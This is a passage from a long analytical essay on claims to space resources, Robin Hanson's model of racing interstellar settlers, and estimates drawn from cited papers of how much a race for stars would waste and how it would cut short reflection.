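| US Act, 2015 | The US claims no sovereignty | Yes | American citizens and companies |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | No country can | Yes | Nobody, since they are not binding |

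Under American law, a company can gain ownership of an asteroid's ore by being the first to extract it, but it can't own the ground. Oil producers in the United States long worked under a similar *rule of capture*. Whoever pumped the oil owned it, even if it had flowed from under a neighbor's land, so neighbors drilled more wells than they needed and pumped as fast as they could. Asteroid miners have the same reason to hurry, since they own only what they remove.

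The Artemis Accords partly address this with *safety zones*, temporary areas around an operation where other users are supposed to coordinate before they enter. These zones are sensible because a landing rocket can blast a neighbor's equipment with dust. But the Moon's most useful sites, such as ridges near the poles that are almost always in sunlight, are few and often only a few kilometres across, so a station and its safety zone could take up much of one without anybody claiming to own it. GZERO Media's *Who will win the new space race* reports that the United States wants to create a "lunar economy" and that China has similar plans, so the first test of these rules is likely to come on the Moon.

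Asteroid mining is further off. Brookings Register reports that there is no viable commercial model for bringing space resources back to Earth for sale, so a claim is worth little today, and governments would give up little by agreeing on rules now. Since 2022, a working group of the United Nations committee on outer space has been drafting principles on space resources, which would be recommendations rather than a treaty. It is due to finish in 2027.

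MacAskill notes that the Outer Space Treaty seems to treat the rest of the solar system as secondary to the Moon, repeatedly referring to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", and that it is unclear which private uses of space would break the treaty. Its drafters had no reason to think about industries that double every few months. Any member can leave the treaty with one year's notice. If industry doubled every month, a country could give notice, wait out the year and still start making claims long before the others agreed on new rules.

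## Hanson's model of uncoordinated interstellar settlement

Outside the solar system, distance makes any agreement about unclaimed resources much harder to enforce. If settlers broke the rules at a star 100 light-years away, the news would take a century to reach Earth, and a response would take more than another century. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled how people might settle the stars if nobody could enforce a claim to an empty one. He concluded that the settlers at the frontier would eventually be those who valued staying there above almost everything else and who would use up any resource that helped them move faster.

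Hanson was mainly trying to improve the search for aliens, but he suggested that the model might also describe our own descendants. Ten years later, he wrote about those descendants in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), an essay about life a million years from now.

### Probes, stars and first arrivals

A *probe* is an uncrewed, self-replicating craft that settles a star system. Hanson calls probes "seeds" and the stars they settle "oases". In his model, a probe reaches a star and grows into a colony, which turns raw material into factories and launchers. The colony then sends many new probes toward stars farther out. Most fail on the way because of internal faults or collisions with dust, and the survivors repeat the cycle.

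Four assumptions do most of the work:

- Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star, so the first probe to land there gets it.
- Settlers have different values, or values that can change.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- The wave of settlement travels far enough, without meeting a wave from another civilization, for the fastest settlers to take over the frontier.

To simplify, Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that everyone has the same designs, and that a probe that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another. Until a later part of the paper, he treats all stars as having the same resources.

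Hanson uses differences in settlers' values to explain who ends up at the frontier. His equations treat all settlers as having the same preferences, which is consistent with this because they describe how those winners behave once everyone else has fallen behind.

### The growth formula

The central quantity, *G*, is the number of probes that one colony can expect to deliver to the next place its descendants will settle:

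G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) A(b(v,h)x))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the distance each probe flies and *v* is its speed, so *x/v* is the flight time.
- *T* is the time from one landing to the next, so *T − x/v* is how long the colony grows before it launches.
- *R* is the resources the colony has by then, after paying for its launch equipment.
- *h* is the hardness of a probe, meaning how well it withstands the hazards of the flight.
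- *C* is the cost of one more probe, which depends on its speed and hardness.
- *b* sets how quickly probes fail as they travel, which also depends on speed and hardness.
- *A* is the number of probes the colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the distance.

Dividing *R* by *C* gives the number of probes launched, and dividing that by *A* gives the number that arrive. At the very front, every star ahead is still empty, so each arrival founds a colony. The settlers who stay at the front are those who solve this problem:

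maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Here *x/T* is the average speed of advance, including the years spent at each star. If *G* is below 1, a group of settlers shrinks with every generation until it disappears. If *G* is above 1, the group has resources to spare, so some of its members could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still maintain their numbers, and their descendants would leave the rest behind. This continues until nobody at the front has anything to spare and *G* is exactly 1. On average, only one of the probes each colony launches then survives to settle a new star.

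The figure of one applies to a flat frontier. When the frontier curves outward, there are more stars to settle at each step, so settlers must slow down slightly to let more probes survive.

### A small example

Suppose probes fly at half the speed of light and each uses one unit of resources. Half of the probes still working fail every 10 light-years, so a colony must launch 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for one to survive a flight of 100 light-years. A new colony spends decades getting established, then grows quickly, and then slows down as it uses up the best material. It has enough resources for 64 probes after 60 years, 1,024 after 80 years and 4,096 after 120 years.

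| Years of growth | Probes launched | Distance that one survives | Years from landing to landing | Speed of advance, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | 60 light-years | 180 | 33.3% |
| 80 | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 280 | 35.7% |
| 120 | 4,096 | 120 light-years | 360 | 33.3% |

Launching after 80 years is the fastest of the three choices. Suppose some settlers launch at 80 years but aim only 90 light-years ahead. On average, two probes per colony survive instead of one, so their numbers double each generation, but they advance at only 34.6% of the speed of light. After 10,000 years they are 110 light-years behind the settlers who aimed for 100. Settlers who aimed for 110 light-years would advance faster still, at 36.7%, but on average only half a probe per colony would survive, so they would soon die out.

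The example also shows that faster settlement uses more resources. Settlers in no hurry could cover the same 100 light-years in ten hops of 10 light-years, launching two probes each time after 60 years of growth. They would arrive after 800 years instead of 280, but they would use 20 probes instead of 1,024. They would also have 62 units left for other purposes at every stop, whereas a colony at the front has none.

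### How racing settlers behave

Hanson finds that these settlers would spend far more on tougher probes. If doubling a probe's hardness halves the rate at which probes fail, a colony needs only the square root of the original number. In the example, it could send 32 hardened probes instead of 1,024 ordinary ones, so it would spend up to 32 times as much on each. The effect is larger when each probe is less likely to succeed. A trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard.

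Individual probes always fly faster than the frontier advances, because colonies also spend time growing. While a colony's resources double every few years, it gains more by waiting than it loses through the delay, so it launches only once growth has begun to slow. Hanson infers that settlers with these preferences wouldn't leave our own solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed, which would reverse the historical trend. Claimants in the asteroid race do almost the opposite and arrive too early, because they want one particular asteroid, whereas Hanson's settlers want to be as far ahead as possible many generations later.

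Bad luck makes some settlers fall behind, where other people already occupy many of the stars. Hanson describes their choices with a second equation:

U = max (G × Q × U′)

*U* is the value of landing at a star now, *Q* is the chance that a probe's next target is still empty when it arrives, and *U′* is the value of landing there. If 90% of stars are occupied and a probe picks one blindly, *Q* is 10%. If an occupied star is a tenth as likely as an empty one to look empty to the probe's instruments, *Q* rises to 53%. Settlers behind the front therefore put more resources into finding out which stars are empty. They also stay longer at each star and accept poorer ones. If all their probes are equally hard, they send more of them and send them more slowly.

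In the 1998 model, almost all the probes leave a star at once, but a few colonists may remain. They usually do not settle down and build something lasting, because they have inherited their ancestors' preference for racing. If the mass launch has slowed growth at their star, they want to leave as soon as they can and try to catch up.

### What the fire leaves behind

Hanson's model predicts that settlers would leave large regions full of unused resources, though the paper's title might suggest that they consume everything. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to help settlers who are racing. Some stars would also never be settled, because once empty stars are rare enough, even a colony's whole stock of probes will usually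 fail to find one.

Hanson uses this prediction to explain why the sky looks uninhabited. He cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of the light from each. He suggests that settlers could have passed through this part of the galaxy long ago, taken whatever supported rapid growth, and missed the Earth. He acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that civilizations that expand between the stars may be so rare that none ever came near us. The two explanations predict different observations. When he announced the paper in March 1998, Hanson wrote that his model predicts "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds". It also predicts a distant, active frontier.

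A slower wave of settlers with different preferences could follow the racers and use the resources they ignored. If the second wave moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume that the first did, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49.

In 2008 Hanson gave more weight to colonists who choose to stay. A group of settlers can remain competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources behind at stars far from the front. Even a few such colonists would change those regions from "dead and empty to lively and full", because they could develop their own star and then resettle the abandoned ones nearby. Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed star takes far fewer resources than invading it, so whoever stays first can stay indefinitely. The race selects only weakly against staying and hardly at all among ways of staying, so it is a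 poor guide to what these colonists would do with their stars.

The outcome looks much less bleak in the 2008 essay than in the 1998 paper, though neither establishes how much would be lost. That depends partly on how much of a star's energy a colony could release quickly, which is why Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the scale of the waste "pretty unclear".

### The period when coordination still works

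According to Hanson's 2008 essay, the result depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era", which begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. If the solar system is still growing or innovating quickly at that stage, it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who has broken the rules. Such reprisals become harder as growth and innovation slow. Once enough settlers with different aims are moving away fast enough, no threat or reward from home can influence the frontier.

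Suppose rule-breakers leave 50 years before a pursuer. If better technology lets the pursuer advance 10% faster, it catches them after 500 years. If it advances only 1% faster, it needs 5,000 years, and by then the rule-breakers have settled many more stars. If both sides have the same technology, the pursuer never catches them.

In Hanson's 1998 paper, the settlers most intent on winning should wait to leave until growth at home slows, which is also when the rest of humanity is losing its ability to stop them. People who want rules for the frontier therefore can't count on an early departure to warn them.

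At the opposite extreme, Hanson imagines a strong central government that lasts a million years and keeps every settler's personality nearly identical. Such a government could make settlement as slow as it wanted. A world of personal AIs would start far from that case, with billions of users whose goals would differ even after reflection and no authority above them.

Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He doesn't claim that the uncoordinated future is likely, and he says he is neither recommending it nor warning against it.

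### Whether faithful copies would stop selection

According to Hanson, an evolutionary analysis of the frontier needs personalities that stay stable from one generation to the next, enough generations, and enough variation. Faithful personal AIs might remove the variation. In biology, variation comes largely from copying errors, but a probe could store the goals its principal holds on reflection in digital form and check every copy against the original.

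Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that competition among things that copy themselves isn't enough to make them evolve. He relied on an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form is

change in average characteristic = covariance (relative fitness, characteristic)

Fitness here means success in leaving descendants, and covariance measures how much two things vary together. If taller animals have more offspring and pass on their height, average height rises. If every animal is the same height, the covariance is zero and average height stays the same. Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that a single altered bit would scramble the whole message. A miscopied machine would fail completely instead of working slightly differently, so natural selection would have no new variants to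 act on.

Copying this accurate seems achievable. If colonies at 100 billion stars each launched 1,024 probes, they would make about 10¹⁴ copies. A standard 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the data, would miss about one random error in 10⁷⁷. Perry Metzger (2004), arguing with Yudkowsky by email, thought that variation would arise anyway and that any change at all creates competing classes. He also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that selection requires frequent deaths to free up resources. His conclusion holds at an expanding frontier, where new stars provide room for new colonies even if nobody dies.

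A more serious weakness of exact copying is that it preserves every difference that existed at the start. Suppose one principal tells her probes to aim 100 light-years ahead and another tells his to aim 90, and both sets of AIs follow and copy their goals faithfully. In the earlier example, the first principal's settlers are 110 light-years ahead after 10,000 years, and every colony at the front is hers. Her advantage lasts as long as the race does, whereas with poor copying the descendants might drift until the two groups were indistinguishable.

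*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls replicators that multiply and inherit traits but never vary "units of selection" rather than "units of evolution". They can't develop anything new, but one kind can still displace another. Hanson's model requires only displacement, since the settlers can design excellent probes by thinking. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a type of settler that was very rare at the beginning could still come to dominate Hanson's frontier. Hanson writes that one or two settlers who want to win no matter what may be enough, given enough generations.

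Two simulations without mutation give Hanson's model some support. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares a civilization that expands at 50% of the speed of light with one that expands at 52% but takes ten times as long to fill the space it reaches. The slower expander fills more of the universe early on, but the faster one later overtakes it. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (Starling and Forgan, 2013) gives each civilization a fixed place on a scale from caring for its planet to exhausting it. When no civilization could leave its planetary system, about five times as many of the most careful ones survived as of the most exhausting ones. Once travel between stars was fast enough, the exhausting ones dominated. But Starling and Forgan allowed only the exhausting civilizations to travel between stars, so they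 partly built this result into the model.

Initial differences are very likely if many people can launch probes. If only one person in a billion would, on reflection, want to expand as fast as possible whatever the consequences, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one such person exists among eight billion. If only a thousand people can afford a probe, the chance that one of them is such a person falls to one in a million. The number of people able to launch may therefore matter more than how accurately their AIs copy themselves.

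Selection also acts on what settlers do, regardless of why they do it. Principals with quite different goals might all decide to expand at top speed first and pursue those goals later. Selection would then have no difference in speed to act on, but the race would still use the same resources.

New variation could arise even without copying errors. Some principals will want their probes to found societies of living people, who will have their own values and perhaps their own personal AIs. Forethought expects colonies across billions of galaxies to diverge slowly from their parent civilizations through cultural change. Only a colony run entirely by copies of one AI with fixed goals would avoid this.

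A simple fault could also matter if it removed a restraint. Yudkowsky points out that most small defects would barely affect how fast a machine reproduces. But suppose a principal has told her probes to use no more than a tenth of each star's resources for launching, and a hidden design flaw makes one colony ignore that limit. Its descendants could spread faster than all the others without evolving any complex adaptation. A checksum would not prevent this, because each colony would copy the flawed design exactly.

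Faithful AIs do little to weaken Hanson's other assumptions. A colony directed by a loyal AI still serves its principal's goals, but it is independent of everyone else, which is the kind of autonomy the model needs. Loyalty to one principal also doesn't create property rights in an empty star. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could in principle stop competition from pushing the world toward an outcome almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. Hanson's 2008 essay already assumes a strong advantage for defenders, but the race still happens because nobody can defend a star before reaching it.

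The assumption of enough generations is easier to doubt. Hanson supposes that no probe can reliably and quickly fly a million light-years in one voyage, so settlers must stop often. Crossing our galaxy in hops of 100 light-years would take hundreds of generations. If probes could fly directly from the solar system to distant galaxies, a small difference in speed would compound over far fewer generations, and the first people to launch would have much more influence over who settled where.

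## How much an interstellar race would waste

Hanson described how racers at the frontier would behave, but he never estimated what share of the universe's resources they would use up. That share could be less than a millionth or more than half. Nobody disputes that going faster takes far more energy close to the speed of light, or that the last few percent of that speed save little time. People disagree about whether racers who already have fast probes could gain anything by using more resources.

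### The price of speed

According to the theory of relativity, a probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and *c* is the speed of light. The term *mc²* is the probe's *rest energy*, which is what its mass would release if someone could convert all of it. Near the speed of light, the kinetic energy grows without limit while the journey time hardly changes.

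| Speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of rest energy | Years to cross a million light-years | Mass used to deliver 1 kg and stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 2,000,000 | 2 kg |
| 0.9c | 1.29 | 1,111,100 | 10 kg |
| 0.99c | 6.09 | 1,010,100 | 100 kg |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 kg |

On a trip of a million light-years, travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes 3.5 times the energy and saves about 9,100 years, under 1% of the travel time. Using even more energy could save at most about another 1,000 years, because light takes a million years to cover the distance.

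The last column accounts for slowing down. A launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but the probe has to carry its own fuel for stopping. Even with an ideal rocket that turns all its fuel into light, the probe must set out with √((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)) times the mass that arrives. That is 14 times at 0.99c and 45 times at 0.999c, and the launcher has to accelerate all of it. The probe's starting mass plus the mass converted into launch energy comes to 1/(1 − v/c) kg for every kilogram delivered. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c therefore takes ten times the resources if the probe has to stop, compared with 3.5 times if it doesn't.

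Engines that people can imagine building do much worse. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how heavy a probe must be at launch to bring 30 grams to a stop:

| Launch speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8c | 208 grams | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | More than Jupiter |

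Someone settling the universe alone would have little reason to use ten times as many resources to arrive 1% sooner. But if a star belongs to whoever lands first, arriving 9,100 years before a rival is as good as arriving a million years before, so rivals may keep using more resources to get ahead of each other even when this saves little time.

A physical limit on speed might limit the waste. Near the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg (2018) estimates in *Space races* that a one-metre cube would reach 1,800 kelvin, roughly the melting point of iron, at 99.7% of the speed of light. A metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre could travel at up to about 99.995%. By the formula above, delivering a kilogram at that speed would use about 18 tonnes of mass. The Sun's mass would be enough for 10²⁶ such deliveries, so racers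 could hardly use up much of the universe on speed alone unless they sent enormous payloads.

### Every reachable galaxy for six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why no aliens have reached the Earth, so they worked out how hard it would be to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a machine that can copy itself from local materials. They take 30 grams as a reasonable mass for this machine, partly because an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak tree, and use 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design, as an upper limit. In their scenario, solar collectors built from material taken from Mercury power the electromagnetic guns that launch the probes.

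| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time needed, using all the collectors' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-tonne payload, the times rise to between 938 and 11,400 years. Even 11,400 years of sunlight is about a millionth of what the Sun will emit in its lifetime.

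Settlement uses few resources in Armstrong and Sandberg's model because probes fly directly to their targets. A probe coasting through empty space uses no fuel, so reaching a distant galaxy takes longer than reaching a near one but requires hardly more fuel. They estimate that two or three generations of probes would be enough to settle every reachable star. Hanson's model depends on selection for the fastest settlers, which would have little time to work over so few generations.

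Some of the energy that seems to go into racing would be worth spending even without rivals, because the universe is expanding and a faster probe can reach more galaxies. A probe launched at 0.99c can reach 36 times as many as one launched at 0.5c. Above 0.99c the gain shrinks. Sandberg puts the farthest distance that anything could reach at 4.71 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), compared with 4.09 billion for a probe launched at 0.99c, so going faster would add at most about 50% more galaxies.

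Armstrong and Sandberg describe a civilization that agrees on one plan and has no rivals. They concede that their fission rocket assumes optimistic efficiency, and that dust inside our galaxy may rule out launching straight from the Sun, so the first probes might need staging points outside the galaxy. They find that settling the universe could take few resources, but racers could still choose to use far more.

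### What a fast expander would spend

*Space races* takes up that question. Sandberg assumes a civilization that can do anything physics allows, including complete conversion of mass into energy. It makes probes from a fraction *f* of its mass and converts the rest to launch them. Each probe then gets *(1 − f)/f* times its rest energy, so γ = 1/f and

v = c√(1 − f²)

Probes fly at 0.87c if half of the mass goes into them and the rest is used for energy, and at 0.995c if only a tenth goes into them. For a civilization that wants its probes to reach every point in a sphere at the same moment, and as early as possible, the best split is about 27% for probes and 73% for energy.

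On this basis, one solar system's mass is enough to send 5,400 tonnes of probes at γ = 3.7 (0.96c) to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. If the probes used ideal rockets to stop, about 740 tonnes would arrive at each star, more than Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for a payload.

Sandberg then adds a rival from the same civilization. If both groups can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group's best hope is secrecy. It could put all its resources into a few targets and get there first, as long as the richer group didn't find out and respond.

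A group can also win the race by gathering nearby resources before it launches. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. The second group can travel at only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses them to power a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

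This strategy uses up nearby stars to gain speed, but the amount it would use is limited. Sandberg calculates that to reach γ = 100 million, where even the faint radiation that fills space becomes an obstacle, a civilization would have to gather resources from only 464 times as far away as it would for γ = 2. This is because the volume it can gather from grows with the cube of the distance. He concludes that powering the fastest possible expansion would use a very small part of the resources the civilization could reach.

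He makes an exception for rivals who have all reached the top speed. None of them can then win by going faster, so each probe is something like a lottery ticket, and a group that sends more probes wins more stars. Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy has the same structure, and in it two equal rivals each use up half of what they already own.

### Whether more spending keeps paying

Greenblatt thinks that launching huge numbers of fast probes would take very few resources, but said that he held this view loosely and hadn't studied the question closely. Dai first answered with a language model's argument that racers would have to burn almost everything, because the energy a probe needs grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Another participant objected that a probe already extremely close to that speed gains no meaningful advantage from going slightly faster. Dai mostly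 accepted this and offered other reasons why using more resources might still be worthwhile.

His first reason was that racers could send more ships, including warships to escort the settlers. Racers travelling at Sandberg's 0.96c would burn a tenth of all the stars only if they sent each star a fleet as heavy as 9,000 Earths. A fleet that size seems absurd for settling an empty star, but perhaps not for fighting over one. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by taking a star from its owner, since the owner could destroy the resources first and leave the invader with nothing. If he is right, warships are useful only until somebody has taken possession of the star.

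Dai also suggested that direct flights might become impractical or uncompetitive beyond about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. Crossing the reachable universe would then take roughly 100 hops, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of galaxies. That many hops would restore the long chain of generations that Hanson's model depends on and give far more colonies a reason to launch.

The share of stars burned depends on the number of hops. Suppose every colony that launches burns its whole star and founds *k* new colonies. The last generation has nowhere left to go, so only about one colony in *k* ever launches. Half of the stars burn if *k* is 2, and 0.1% burn if *k* is 1,000. Colonies that launched and lost would add to the total, and Dai argues that there would be many of them.

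He also suggested that racers might convert a star's mass into energy quickly, for example by feeding it into very small black holes, which evaporate into radiation. Without such a method, racers would depend largely on starlight, which stars release slowly. An average star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). If racers captured all the light of a star like the Sun for a million years, they would use about 7 parts in 100 million of its mass. Another participant in the exchange similarly noted that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. He had once thought Hanson was probably right about the waste, but he lowered his confidence to about 30% after studying the question.

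*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more pessimistic case. It proposes probes that collect matter and copy themselves while still moving, so that a swarm reaches every part of a galaxy at once. An inert probe that arrived 20,000 years before the swarm would have had time to spread across at most 20,000 light-years of our galaxy's 100,000 light-year width. To use matter that it passes, the swarm has to accelerate some of it to its own speed by throwing the rest backwards, leaving it hard for latecomers to use. The post concludes that a large share of all reachable resources might end up as rocket exhaust.

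A commenter replied that picking up matter at such speeds would slow the probes badly, and that detours would add more time than the extra speed saved. The arithmetic supports the second objection, since a probe flying at 0.999c arrives later than one flying straight at 0.99c if its route is more than 0.9% longer. In response, *Relativistic Colonization* argues that probes could stop rarely and still average over 0.9c, but it leaves open what would happen to the energy left in the exhaust.

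### Using energy before the universe cools

A race could also lead people to use resources too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that a civilization wanting to do as much computing as possible should lie dormant until the universe is much colder. They call this *aestivation*, the summer counterpart of hibernation, and propose it as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens. Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least

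E = kT ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can in principle do most of their work without erasing anything, but correcting errors requires erasure.

The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. In 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the same energy could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this calculation, the Earth's mass could then support more computing than the whole observable universe could now. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a more practical date, 270 billion years from now, when the temperature reaches 10⁻⁸ kelvin and further cooling stops reducing errors. Waiting until then would let the same energy do about 300 million times as much computing.

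If this is right, racers could waste less by burning fuel than by using resources too early. Burning half of a galaxy's mass halves its future computing, however large the benefit of waiting. But an owner who fears losing a star before the cold era has a reason to use it now, even though that would yield almost none of the computing it could provide later. *Space races* warns of losses by a factor of 10³⁰ from such early use.

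Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument is wrong about where the heat has to go. They say the basic resource for erasing bits is *negentropy*, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. A civilization that controls a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the work to erase bits, and store the resulting disorder in the cold object. The number of bits it can erase this way doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so it gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

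Waiting would pay only after the civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and let that matter settle to a single temperature. The remaining resource would be the difference between this temperature, *T₁*, and the temperature of space, *T₂*. The number of bits it could erase is then proportional to

T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂)

If the matter is at 10 kelvin and space is at 3 kelvin, this comes to 1.13. If the civilization waits until space is at 0.003 kelvin, it rises to about 3,300. A civilization that used the temperature difference immediately, and then used each small difference that followed, would gain almost nothing after the first round.

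This reply removes most of the penalty for using resources early, provided that a civilization keeps the disorder it creates in matter it controls. Bennett and colleagues warn that a civilization loses some of the later gain if it dumps heat into space while space is still warm, and racers in a hurry would probably do that. Their analysis also adds a reason to race, because even inert matter can help store disorder, so cooling makes it worth controlling as much of the universe as possible. They caution that their model is crude and that the benefit of waiting might disappear in a more realistic universe. Their basic objection still seems sound to the extent that it relies only on standard thermodynamics, so the factor of 10³⁰ is a poor guide to how much a race would waste.

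### When divided mass is worth less

Resources could also lose value when they are divided among different owners, even if nobody uses them up. Dai's example is a black hole, whose capacity to absorb disorder grows with the square of its mass, so several small black holes can absorb less in total than one with their combined mass. Larger black holes are also colder. One with the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, so a civilization could dump heat into it without waiting for space to cool.

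Suppose one owner has 3 units of mass and another has 2. If capacity grows with the square of mass, two separate black holes provide 3² + 2² = 13 units of capacity, while a single shared one provides 5² = 25. In general, *n* equal owners who keep their mass apart get 1/*n* of the capacity they could have together. Burning mass also does more damage under this rule, because losing half of it removes three-quarters of the capacity.

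Dai has suggested dividing the gain by the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Each owner gets the average of what she would add across every possible order of joining. The owner with 3 units adds 9 by joining first and 21 by joining second, so she gets 15. The other gets 10. Both do better than they would alone, and their shares are proportional to their mass.

The physics of merging black holes supports part of this idea. Opatrný and Richterek's *Black hole heat engine* describes a way to merge two black holes without increasing the total disorder. The resulting black hole has less mass than the original two combined, and the difference becomes useful work. For two equal black holes, this work equals 29% of their combined mass.

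It is much less certain that advanced computers would work this way. A 2023 paper co-written by the physicist Zaza Osmanov claims that black holes store quantum information more efficiently than anything else, so all sufficiently advanced civilizations would eventually use them in computers. But the paper's prediction that people could detect radiation from those computers requires small, hot black holes, while Dai's gain comes from very large, cold ones. The extra capacity would also have no value to a principal who wants a good life for a few thousand people.

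Distance limits how much mass anyone could pool. The expansion of the universe will separate clusters of galaxies from one another within roughly 100 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization could move distant matter into one supercluster, a large group of galaxies, but would use up about 92% of the reachable mass on the way. It would end up with roughly 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster. If value grew with the square of mass, this combined mass would be worth about 200 times as much as all the original matter left in separate superclusters. Valuing mass this way would justify using up most of the reachable mass even without a race, so the amount used up is not by itself a measure of waste.

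### What decides the size of the loss

The range of a single flight depends heavily on dust. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy Armstrong and Sandberg's probe. They calculate that 31 probes must set out for each of the farthest galaxies for one to arrive, which they round up to 40. That number grows exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as much dust, each galaxy would need about 700 trillion probes, and with a hundred times as much, direct flights would be impossible for an unshielded probe. Better shielding could help, and Armstrong and Sandberg think they have overestimated the dust. But astronomers know little about the largest grains between galaxies, and depending on those grains, settlers might be able to cross the universe in two or three stages or might need a hundred.

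How long racers keep spending resources on a star depends on how easy it is to defend. A setting is *defence-dominant* if holding a resource takes far fewer resources than seizing it. In that case, the race for a star ends at the first secure landing, and most later spending is pointless. If attackers have the advantage, every owner must keep devoting resources to protection, and Dai's warships would matter more than the probes. Both possibilities are theoretical, since nobody has fought over a star.

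Forethought says in its August 2026 post that, in the worst case, a race could consume much of the value the universe might otherwise have held. The largest uncertainty is still how quickly anyone could extract a star's energy. One way would be to feed the star to small black holes, but this might be hard. A black hole of a million tonnes would turn entirely into radiation within about 3,000 years, but it would be much smaller than a proton and therefore very difficult to feed. Consuming a star like the Sun would take about 2 × 10²¹ of them.

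How much a race would waste depends on how much energy racers can extract quickly compared with how much patient owners could extract eventually. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of its fuel's mass into energy. If racers could use only fusion, while patient owners would one day convert mass completely, racers could use up about 1% of the energy the owners would have had. If nobody ever improves on fusion, racers who could fuse a star's fuel quickly might use up nearly all the energy it could ever provide.

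## What a race does to reflection, and which goals it favours

Racing also leaves people less time to think. A principal with a personal AI is supposed to work out what they value before acting on it. But if a star belongs to whoever reaches it first, someone who reflects for a century may lose it to someone who reflected for an afternoon.

Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a 2025 online comment that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect longer at a disadvantage and make it harder to set up safeguards everywhere. He thought that, without serious precautions, this could destroy about as much value as competition from settlers who care only about expanding.

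### Waiting together and waiting alone

If everyone waited, humanity would lose very little. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. The expansion of space shrinks the radius of this region by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies.

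Ord estimates that even waiting a million years would put only 0.02% of these galaxies out of reach. The loss would rise to 2% after 100 million years, about 20% after a billion years and about 80% after 10 billion. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2% of the speed of light. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the relative loss is what matters, so the receding galaxies give humanity no reason to rush. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what people do with each galaxy by that much. His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which most cosmologists accept but some evidence calls into question.

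Someone who waits while others launch can lose far more. Suppose two principals can both launch probes at 99% of the speed of light, and one launches now while the other reflects for 1,000 years. If both had waited, each would have lost one part in 5 million of their share. Because only the second waits, the first principal's probes reach every star 1,000 years before the second's, and the second may get nothing.

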